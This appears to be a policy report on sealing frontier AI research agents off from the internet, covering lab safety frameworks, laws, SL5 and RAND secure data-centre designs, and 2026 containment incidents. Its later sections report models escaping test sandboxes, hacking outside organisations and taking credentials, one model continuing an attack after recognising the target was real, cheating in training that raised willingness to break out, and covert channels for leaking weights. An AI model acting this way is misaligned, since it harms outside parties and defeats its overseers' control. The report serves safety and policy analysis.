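Hacking ability could reasonably lead to isolation sooner, because it is the ability that makes ordinary barriers unreliable. OpenAI built a test from the kinds of software that its internal systems use to run code and control network traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, up from one for its predecessor. There are further barriers behind the components tested, but the change from one model to the next is large.

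Anthropic's experience was similar, and its formal thresholds mattered even less. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said its scaling policy had not required it to do so. For the first time, it also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it was concerned that the model might damage internal systems.

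### What "first" can mean

If any dangerous capability counts, research agents were not the first systems to cross a threshold. OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology by June 2025. It deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first rated Critical in September. The self-improvement rating came last. OpenAI released these models to the public with safeguards rather than running them in sealed facilities, so crossing a threshold first is a poor guide to which system a developer will isolate first.

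A single model can be both the hacking candidate and the research candidate, as Astra is. OpenAI's staff use it as a coding agent, but because of its skill at hacking, the company put it through new alignment tests and a period of restricted use before making it widely available to them. This is a cybersecurity case if systems are classified by the threshold they crossed, but a research case if they are classified by the work they do.

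For the question of isolation, the job a system does is a better guide than the ability that put it over a threshold, because the job determines how much computing power, code and human contact the system will need inside. "First" should therefore mean the first job that an above-threshold model does in a sealed deployment. By this definition, research agents could be first even if a laboratory seals them because they are good at breaking into computers, long before it believes that any of them could replace a researcher.

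## What company policies and laws require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised to act when a model crosses their AI research threshold, but none has promised to isolate the model from outside networks. The main laws on frontier AI don't require isolation either. The companies' policies rely mostly on protecting the weights and monitoring the models, while the laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks.

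### The companies' policies

OpenAI's thresholds come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, the company said it would revise that framework. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

| Policy | Measures at the AI research threshold | Guards against | Status |
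|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Layered security, including a segmented network, encryption and minimal staff access | Theft, by outsiders or staff | Requirement |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Theft and misbehaviour by the model | Requirement |
| Anthropic, for itself | Research into new kinds of security, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed reports | Theft and misbehaviour, mainly through monitoring | Plan that does not depend on rivals |
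| Anthropic, for the industry | A strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe, probably with RAND's Security Level 4 | Theft and misbehaviour | Recommendation |
| Google | A recommended level of weight security, or another that Google judges adequate, plus safeguards for external and high-risk internal use | Theft and misbehaviour | Condition, subject to Google's judgement |

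At High, OpenAI requires thorough but ordinary corporate security. Dividing an internal network into segments makes it harder for a thief to move around inside, but the segments can still connect to the internet. OpenAI attaches no containment measures to this level. For High capability in cybersecurity, however, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, and gives limiting the model's internet access as an illustrative example. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable research agent, is above both thresholds, so OpenAI's duty to guard against the agent's misbehaviour comes from its hacking ability.

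The framework does not specify what the new standard for the Critical level must contain. If a model reaches that level in self-improvement, OpenAI may well reuse the measures it adopted in response to Astra's hacking ability, which included stronger protection for the weights and isolated test environments.

Anthropic's own plan relies on monitoring. It wants to log every critical activity in AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans "moonshot" research into unconventional protection against the best-resourced attackers, which could conceivably lead to an isolated facility. Stricter measures, such as dividing up access so that not even the chief executive could misuse a model, are among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to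 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. It now promises to follow them only where it is confident that other developers are doing so too.

A research agent can fall under Anthropic's policy well before it reaches the research threshold, because a separate row covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic (2026) put Mythos 5 in this category in its June system card. For this category, the company commits to reporting on its models' abilities and its own monitoring. Access restrictions are again a recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

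Google's conditions are the most flexible. Google can accept the security of a model's weights if they are protected as well as those of other models of similar ability. It requires safeguards against misbehaviour in internal use only where it considers that use high-risk. Using an agent to edit the company's training code would presumably count as high-risk, but Google makes that judgement itself. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

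Comparison with other models is a weak standard for isolation, because a company can meet it while leaving its research agents connected if every other company does the same. Under a related clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

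### Laws on internal use

Pistillo gives several arguments that the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, though the question is still open. A company might put a system into service simply by using it, or the Act might apply because the organisation using the system is in the EU. The Act might also apply if people in the EU use the system's output, so it could cover a research agent in a sealed American data centre whose results go to a colleague in Paris.

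The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But according to Kwon and Casper, developers have to provide a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a high-level description of the developer's approach to safety.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They must also send the state confidential summaries every quarter and report incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. Developers choose how to manage the risk, whether by isolation, monitoring or something else, and nobody independently verifies the summaries. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers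 72 hours to report an incident.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but no separate tier for AI research. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the company's own promises probably constrain a research agent more than the law does.

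Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules that governments enacted or proposed in 2025, and a research agent is exposed to all of them:

- **Scope.** It is often unclear whether an internal system counts as deployed or as exempt research.
- **Timing.** Developers assess a system at particular points, but they can retrain an internal one or connect it to new tools at any time.
- **Information.** Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, because these have no outside users to study them or complain.

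A sealed facility would worsen the lack of information, since even fewer people would know what was inside. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

Several proposals in the US Congress would give the government more power over such systems, but none was law in early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would let regulators request a company's code and weights, but Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement applied only to externally released systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would not by itself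 cover a model the company keeps for its own research. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would involve the government most directly in developers' internal work. It would place government evaluators inside companies, allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a financial reason to contain their agents, and the evaluators might see whether they had done so.

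Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would presumably cover isolated research agents as well as connected ones.

### Anthropic's limits on its customers

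When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how customers could use the model for frontier AI development, while its own staff kept using Claude models to build the next ones. It added programs called classifiers that detect requests for work such as building pretraining pipelines, training across many machines and designing AI chips. When a request triggers a classifier, Anthropic's apps send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The developer API blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

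Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifiers also protect its business. Anthropic says they are for safety, because it fears speeding up other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

That reasoning depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than those of the developers it restricts. They may be, but outsiders have limited ways to check. Faster progress at Anthropic could also push its rivals to hurry. The company was at least consistent with its own policy, because the policy's measures for automated AI research did not apply to a model below the threshold.

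The episode suggests that AI research is one of the last uses of a model that a developer will give up. Network isolation wouldn't require giving it up, because staff could keep using the model. A company that already withholds this kind of help from customers also loses little by moving its research agents to a network customers can't reach.

A bigger obstacle is that the public version of the model has the same weights, so isolating a research copy would do little to prevent theft of the weights while other copies stayed on connected servers. Isolation makes more sense for a model that never goes on sale, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2.

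### The competitive argument

The argument that nobody will isolate first assumes that isolation slows research. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports this. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covered. But some of the delay came from moving existing work into new environments, which a company has to do only once. Isolation might slow research much less at a laboratory designed for it from the start.

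The next premise is that rivals may not isolate their AI systems. No law requires them to, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had. When OpenAI announced its pause in reinforcement learning, Anthropic did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

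These premises are meant to show that a developer who isolates alone will fall behind and achieve little. Anthropic argues more generally in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. Google similarly holds that some safeguards reduce risk for society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. Both companies benefit from an argument that excuses them from expensive measures, but it could still be right.

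The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company can delay briefly without losing its position. Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August and isolated higher-risk workloads from the internet. It did this without waiting for a rival to do the same, and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before.

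No law required these pauses, but OpenAI's own framework called for a halt in development once a model reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as something the framework required. OpenAI made that promise in April 2025, when it had no Critical model and the promise was easy to make, and largely kept it when it became harder to keep. This makes it more significant that no company has made a similar promise to isolate its research agents.

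The pauses are also a limited counterexample. Two weeks is short, and OpenAI mainly isolated training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes an approach that contains models in sandboxes during research but relies on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff are using them. OpenAI also doesn't want to slow down alone for long. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among laboratories, backed by government measures that change their incentives.

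Theft by a rival state poses a different problem for the competitive argument, because it gives a developer a selfish reason to isolate. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of a state, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If isolation lowers the chance of a theft during the year by *q*, it saves *qL* months of lead on average. If it slows research by a fraction *d*, it costs 12*d* months of progress over the same year. Isolation is then worthwhile when

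12*d* < *qL*.

With a six-month lead and a 30-percentage-point reduction in the chance of theft, the company should accept a slowdown of up to 15%.

However, this protection works only against the thief, while the slowdown sets the company back against every rival, including those that would never steal from it. A company that worries more about its domestic competitors will tolerate a much smaller slowdown. Anthropic's behaviour in June fits this pattern. It acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the model's safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It released the model anyway, judging that such states were not prioritising these attempts and that the risk was no higher than for other models on the market.

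An automated AI researcher would be more valuable to steal because it could also help the thief build its successors. The developer could then lose more than its present lead, which would justify a larger slowdown from isolation. A law could also change the calculation by requiring every domestic developer to isolate such systems. Isolation would then not put any of them behind domestic rivals, although they could all still fall behind developers abroad.

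## How a sealed data centre would work

The extent to which isolation would slow research depends on what an agent could still do inside a sealed facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building for running a finished model to answer questions. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network for a laboratory's whole research operation. RAND's building would be much easier to construct than that network, but a research agent could do only part of its job there.

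### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND defined each security level by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could expect to withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack whatever looks easy.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as the company's own staff.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable states.
- SL5: the same states' top-priority operations.

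A state gives most of its operations limited time and money, but SL5 is meant to protect against a state that has made the laboratory its top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare the attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that their state has built up over decades. A company that had automated AI research could expect to be targeted this way.

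Many of the extra measures at SL5 guard against threats that ordinary companies ignore. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled attacker can use to recover data, so the draft requires shielded rooms with no wireless devices and further shielding around the racks that process the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate in secret. Traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The developer also has to check hardware for tampering and screen outside data for content designed to corrupt a model.

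### Why SL5 may come too late

The draft standard comes from a non-profit group that works with security staff from several frontier laboratories. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force judges that, by default, developers will probably reach thresholds for automated AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

One reason is that the laboratories have far to go. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3. A few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. This informal estimate, from someone who deals with the companies, is now eighteen months old.

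Another reason is that laboratories cannot buy the missing parts quickly, however much they spend. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing starts, years before a laboratory installs the chips. One such feature is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even while a machine is processing it. The security company Irregular notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. According to the draft standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor for some of their protection, and the security guarantees for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

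Staffing is another obstacle. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much. Frontier engineers also do not want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also argued that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires companies and government to work together.

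The standard was still at version 0.1 when Thiergart and colleagues updated it on 4 June 2026. It had 43 requirements, chosen because they take years to prepare. It does not yet set the limit on data leaving the enclosures that hold the weights. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

The Task Force wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Altman's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If the option became available in January 2028 and a company immediately began the switch but took the full six months, it would reach SL5 in July, four months after Altman's date. Both dates could slip, but AI systems could improve a lot in six months if AI research is accelerating.

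The Task Force's prediction has already come true for one research threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds OpenAI's High level and is publicly available, whereas the draft standard bars public access to anything on an SL5 network. The Task Force is mainly concerned with a later stage, when AI research is close to fully automated, so the more important part of its prediction could still turn out wrong.

### How a request would reach the model and return

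In 2025, Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a company could run inference at SL5 at all. RAND answered in August 2026 that it could, in a building designed solely for that purpose. The design's main elements are strict partitions between parts of the system, one-way links called data diodes, and formally verified protocols for passing data between partitions.

A data diode enforces its direction physically. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing at the receiving end that could send a signal back. A service that takes questions and returns answers needs one diode for each direction, and Uptime Institute (2026) describes products that keep inbound and outbound traffic on separate circuitry in this way. With these elements, a request would travel roughly as follows:

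1. A user sends a question to an intake machine outside the protected area. The machine checks that the user has permission, rewrites the question in a fixed, simple format, and rejects anything that does not fit.
2. The question crosses the inbound diode. An attacker who had taken over the intake machine could push data in through this link but could not pull anything out.
3. A small program passes the question to the partition that holds the weights, where the model generates an answer.
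4. The answer moves to an outgoing partition, which checks its format and length.
5. The answer leaves through the outbound diode, and another machine delivers it to the user. An attacker who had taken over that machine could read answers but could not use the link to send commands in.

Because data cannot travel backwards through a diode, the sender receives no confirmation that a message arrived. Ordinary network software relies on these confirmations, so the builders would have to replace it with simpler software, which might send each message several times.

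The partition around the weights resembles one that companies already use. Anthropic explains that one server prepares a customer's prompt and handles most of the logic of a request, and only a second server, which runs the model, receives the weights. That leaves much less software to protect.

Formal verification makes the boundaries between partitions more trustworthy. It proves mathematically that a design meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test checks only some inputs. A specification might require that no data pass from the weights to the outbound diode without going through the length check. Such proofs are practical only for small components, which is one reason RAND insists on minimal, single-purpose features. RAND's method covers the design from the first concept down to the circuits, since a proof about a program is of little use if the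 chip running it behaves differently.

A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it cannot establish that the model's answer is honest or that code in the answer is safe to run. The two diodes also form a loop, because the service must take in questions and send out answers. An attacker could in principle send in a question that tricks the system into leaking a piece of the weights with each answer. Because the diodes and proofs force everything through one checked route, limiting the data that leaves by that route would make the theft too slow to be worthwhile.

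Such a building counts as a sealed deployment if every user sits at a terminal on a separate classified network. It does not count if users connect from the internet, because that leaves a path, however narrow, between outside networks and the model.

### The price of the inference design

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A model inside could not search the web or call an outside service, so it would have to work with what came in the request or was already in the building. Engineers would need a new proof whenever they changed a verified software component. Repairs would probably be slow if only a few approved people could reach the machines. Comer and Young treat such restrictions as trade-offs between the mission and its protection, and say designers should first decide which losses they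 most need to prevent.

RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security and emergency response users may accept a slow or inflexible service if it is secure, and their work may consist mostly of querying a model that doesn't need to be changed.

RAND also says that builders could use proven technology and start today, which seems to conflict with the Task Force's worries about chips. Most of the difference is probably because RAND has a narrower task in mind. If the machines around the weights run one fixed program in a locked building, the chips don't have to withstand many kinds of attack. In a research facility, new code arrives all the time, and some of it may come from an agent that nobody fully trusts.

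### Where research breaks the design

A research agent that tests a new set of training problems, like the one in the report's opening example, may edit the company's code dozens of times a day, but RAND's building is designed for software that stays the same. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, formal verification could not keep up with a research codebase, which can run to billions of lines at leading laboratories.

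Only the boundary has to be small and fixed, which weakens this objection. If the diodes and the checks on outgoing data work, the agent can rewrite everything else in the building without opening a path to the internet. Code that runs right next to the weights is still a risk, because it could hide pieces of them in legitimate output or weaken the programs that supervise the agent. The boundary would protect against this only as well as it limits outgoing data.

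The inference design also assumes that the model stays the same. Staff load one set of weights, and the system never needs to write them anywhere after that. A long training run, by contrast, regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the whole model from which the run can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a copy that somebody could steal. Researchers also move checkpoints between machines to test, compare and modify them, so a rule that weights never leave their partition is much harder to enforce for training than for inference, where it is easy.

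The limit on outgoing data also depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. This is easily true for a single user's questions, but may not be for a large group of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, where a token is about four characters of text. Together they produce about two megabytes a second. A link fast enough for all of it could carry out a one-terabyte file of weights in under six days. If nine-tenths of the text is reasoning that can stay inside, the link can be a tenth as fast, and the theft would take about two months. A laboratory that wants more agents therefore has to keep more of their work inside the boundary, accept that the weights could be stolen faster, or rely on detecting the theft while it is under way.

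An inference site also has fewer secrets than a site for training frontier models, which contains weights, proprietary algorithms and training data, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Limiting data transfer does little to protect the algorithms. Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which a person could memorise or a model could slip into a short answer. The SL5 network's main physical barrier may therefore give the least protection to a research agent's most valuable product.

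A separate RAND framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), finds that protecting insights against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare. Under the framework, each organisation decides which insights justify them. A company that applied the strictest measures to everything its agents discovered would have to isolate much of its staff too.

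### What a version for research would add

The SL5 draft splits the isolated network in two to handle changing code. Weight enclaves hold the protected models and everything that needs direct access to them, including inference, training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). All software in an enclave must first pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature, and nobody may write code there interactively. The agents' experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves but still within the air gap, and these machines can run new code that has not had full human review.

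In the example, the agent's weights would run in an enclave and its commands would go to a confined machine. There it could edit the training code, then train and compare the two small models, all at close to its usual speed. If the idea worked, somebody would submit the new code for testing and signing before the company used it to train its main model. That run costs far more, so a company might well want a careful review then anyway.

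Research on the most capable model fits less well. The draft puts mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, inside the enclaves because it needs the weights. Any experiment that continues training the newest model needs them too. Researchers who work by testing quick changes to their code would have to get each change approved. These delays would especially slow safety research, because some of it is useful only if it examines the strongest model. "Small" experiments would face the same delays if the models they used became capable enough to need protection.

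Signing each program isn't quite enough, because an attacker who controlled the host computer could combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences, and another is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance. Either would limit researchers' ability to try new kinds of calculation, and the Task Force has not settled whether these methods can work for training, inference and interpretability.

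Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another. To send more data than the limit allows, staff have to carry encrypted storage devices between sites. This might be tolerable for a finished model, but training across several sites normally needs frequent exchanges of updates. A run that exchanges them every minute does so 1,440 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about reinforcement learning that would synchronise once a day by courier, but concede that multi-site training may prove infeasible.

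The facility would also need a way to bring in data. The draft requires staff to hold all outside material in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people to review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An inference site has the same weakness, but a malicious document there may spoil only one answer. In a research facility, it could enter the training data and affect every later model.

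Staff may also weaken the isolation over time. *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that data centre operators often cross the air gaps around their power and cooling controls, using USB drives or remote-access portals, because they need the data for reports and maintenance. Staff at a research facility would have many more reasons to do the same.

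### Plans, prototypes and working facilities

The US government had begun work on standards by the summer of 2026. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The storage zone often takes in data from external systems and may share models with outside parties, so the typical facility they describe is not sealed.

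The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to other work. NIST's guidance is voluntary for companies. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September. A NIST workshop in July also included presentations on the SL5 standard, companion rules for secure rooms, and a RAND standard for SL3. SL3 is closer than SL5 to the level where Thiergart placed most laboratories.

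IFP's proposal is the most explicit about construction. It comes from Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, and predates RAND's inference design. Government agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site. They would then build small pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, much as at the US national laboratories.

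Nevo argues that companies will not build a sealed data centre alone, partly because of competition and because they would not bear all the harm from a theft. According to the proposal, no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier AI while defending it against a top-priority state operation. In August 2026, RAND was still urging interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that they had no finished example to copy. However, a company or government could have built one without announcing it, since secrecy is part of the protection.

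| Project | Stage | Could it support AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) | Draft, with some requirements undecided | Yes, this is a primary purpose |
| Secure inference data centre (RAND) | Published design | Only work that needs no training or new code inside |
| National SL5 programme (IFP) | Proposal | Not the pilots; probably the full-scale sites |
| Data centre security analysis (Guo and Tomlinson) | Draft for comment | It covers training and inference, without requiring isolation |
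| More secure inference server (Anthropic) | Under exploration | It concerns inference only |
| OpenAI's isolated environments for Astra | In use since August 2026 | Yes, mainly for testing and training the model |

OpenAI's environments are the only facilities in the table already in operation, and they restrict network access for particular kinds of work rather than isolating a whole laboratory.

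The order of construction in IFP's proposal affects what developers seal first. Nevo suggests that the pilots could serve government clients and also act as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need the highest protection. A research agent in such a shelter could read results, plan experiments and write code, but machines elsewhere would have to run the experiments. Those machines would be on either a second isolated network, which somebody would have to build, or the company's ordinary network. If the company used its ordinary network, it would have protected the agent's weights from theft but would still be running the agent's code and storing its discoveries on connected machines.

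## Test and training environments without internet access

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each cut some of their most capable models off from the live internet, but only while testing or training them. Laboratories train and test a new model before giving it any real work. One could therefore argue that dangerous models have already run in isolation, and that the first to do so were whichever models a laboratory was testing at the time.

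### Why a model runs before anyone can rate it

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the tester hides a secret on one machine and asks the model to break in from another. The sandbox contains the machines, the tools the model may use and any files it needs. The model's weights usually stay outside the sandbox. One program scores the attempt, and another may watch for forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes guidelines for outside evaluators who run cybersecurity tests. These evaluators should by default block every external connection except the one to the model, and should check this before every evaluation.

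Testers switch off safeguards, such as filters for hacking requests, to find out what the model itself can do. Most customers never get a model without these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), switching them off is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

A developer can't determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so it learns that a model is over a threshold only after running it. Every OpenAI model before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High or lower in cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI began using isolated test environments for Astra only after tests had suggested a Critical rating, so the runs that produced this evidence took place before OpenAI's strictest rules applied.

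A developer can avoid this gap only by treating every new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. It then bears the burden of isolation even when a model turns out not to need it.

Training starts before testing, and a model may cross a threshold partway through reinforcement learning. Developers test snapshots during training, but the model can keep improving between tests. An above-threshold model is therefore more likely to run first in a training environment than in a test sandbox.

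### The incidents and pauses of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, which had a previously unknown software flaw, and entered Hugging Face's systems. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune does not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

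The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar problems. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about.

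In the worst of the three cases, Claude obtained passwords, other credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, code that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so Anthropic was better protected from the model than outsiders were.

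The incidents took place in six runs, or about one in 23,500. This average is a poor guide to the risk in a typical test, since one partner was responsible for all the faulty environments. Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, involving the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed. OpenAI, whose models had also caused incidents in outside evaluators' environments, promised to review how it assesses requests for such access.

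The rules that OpenAI announced on 18 August require a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a single failure should not let a model reach the internet. The strictest version applies to all work with Astra or specialised cybersecurity models, and to any other job related to hacking. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

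On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and that some were still on hold. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers adopted its new guidelines. Until the announcement, Anthropic had appeared to carry on as normal while OpenAI paused reinforcement learning. The argument that a laboratory will slow down only if its rivals do looks weaker than in mid-August, because both companies slowed some of their work within weeks of each other. But both were responding to incidents involving their own models, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither was stopping.

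OpenAI's new rules did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training got online because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic found that the cases had caused very little harm, but on 9 October it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

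Two weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had moved frontier training to stored web content. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes stronger containment for evaluations. Like Anthropic, the company says its restriction will remain only until better safeguards are available.

### Configuration errors and cheating

Among these incidents, only the one at Hugging Face began with models getting past a barrier that was supposed to be working. In the others, somebody had left a connection open, by mistake or on purpose. This is partly encouraging because laboratories can check their configurations more carefully, but it also means that a developer's belief that an environment is closed is weak evidence that it is. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various configuration errors in its sandboxes, although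 none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. But in all four runs that affected one company, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and kept going. Anthropic's newest internal model stopped its attack when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic now advises testers to instruct a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it can't. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

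Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks also contributed. In these tasks, a model can get a high score by cheating instead of doing what the designer intended. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments with this fault, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems beyond it. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

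The experiment used only faulty environments, so it probably overstates the effect of ordinary training. Still, it gives developers a reason to isolate training as well as testing, because a model may become willing to break rules during training. It also suggests that cutting off network access could backfire if it makes tasks impossible. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, since an agent that can't reach its target will often look for another way to finish.

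### What a stored copy of the web can replace

A model that will later search for information and operate websites has to practise doing so. 程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that training without these tasks would no longer resemble the model's future work. OpenAI therefore saved and indexed a large number of real web pages, so that a model can search and browse without sending requests to the live web. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that models can also run code and operate a computer in these environments. The permissions for each task determine which tools, files and services a model gets, and agents meant to work together can share some of them.

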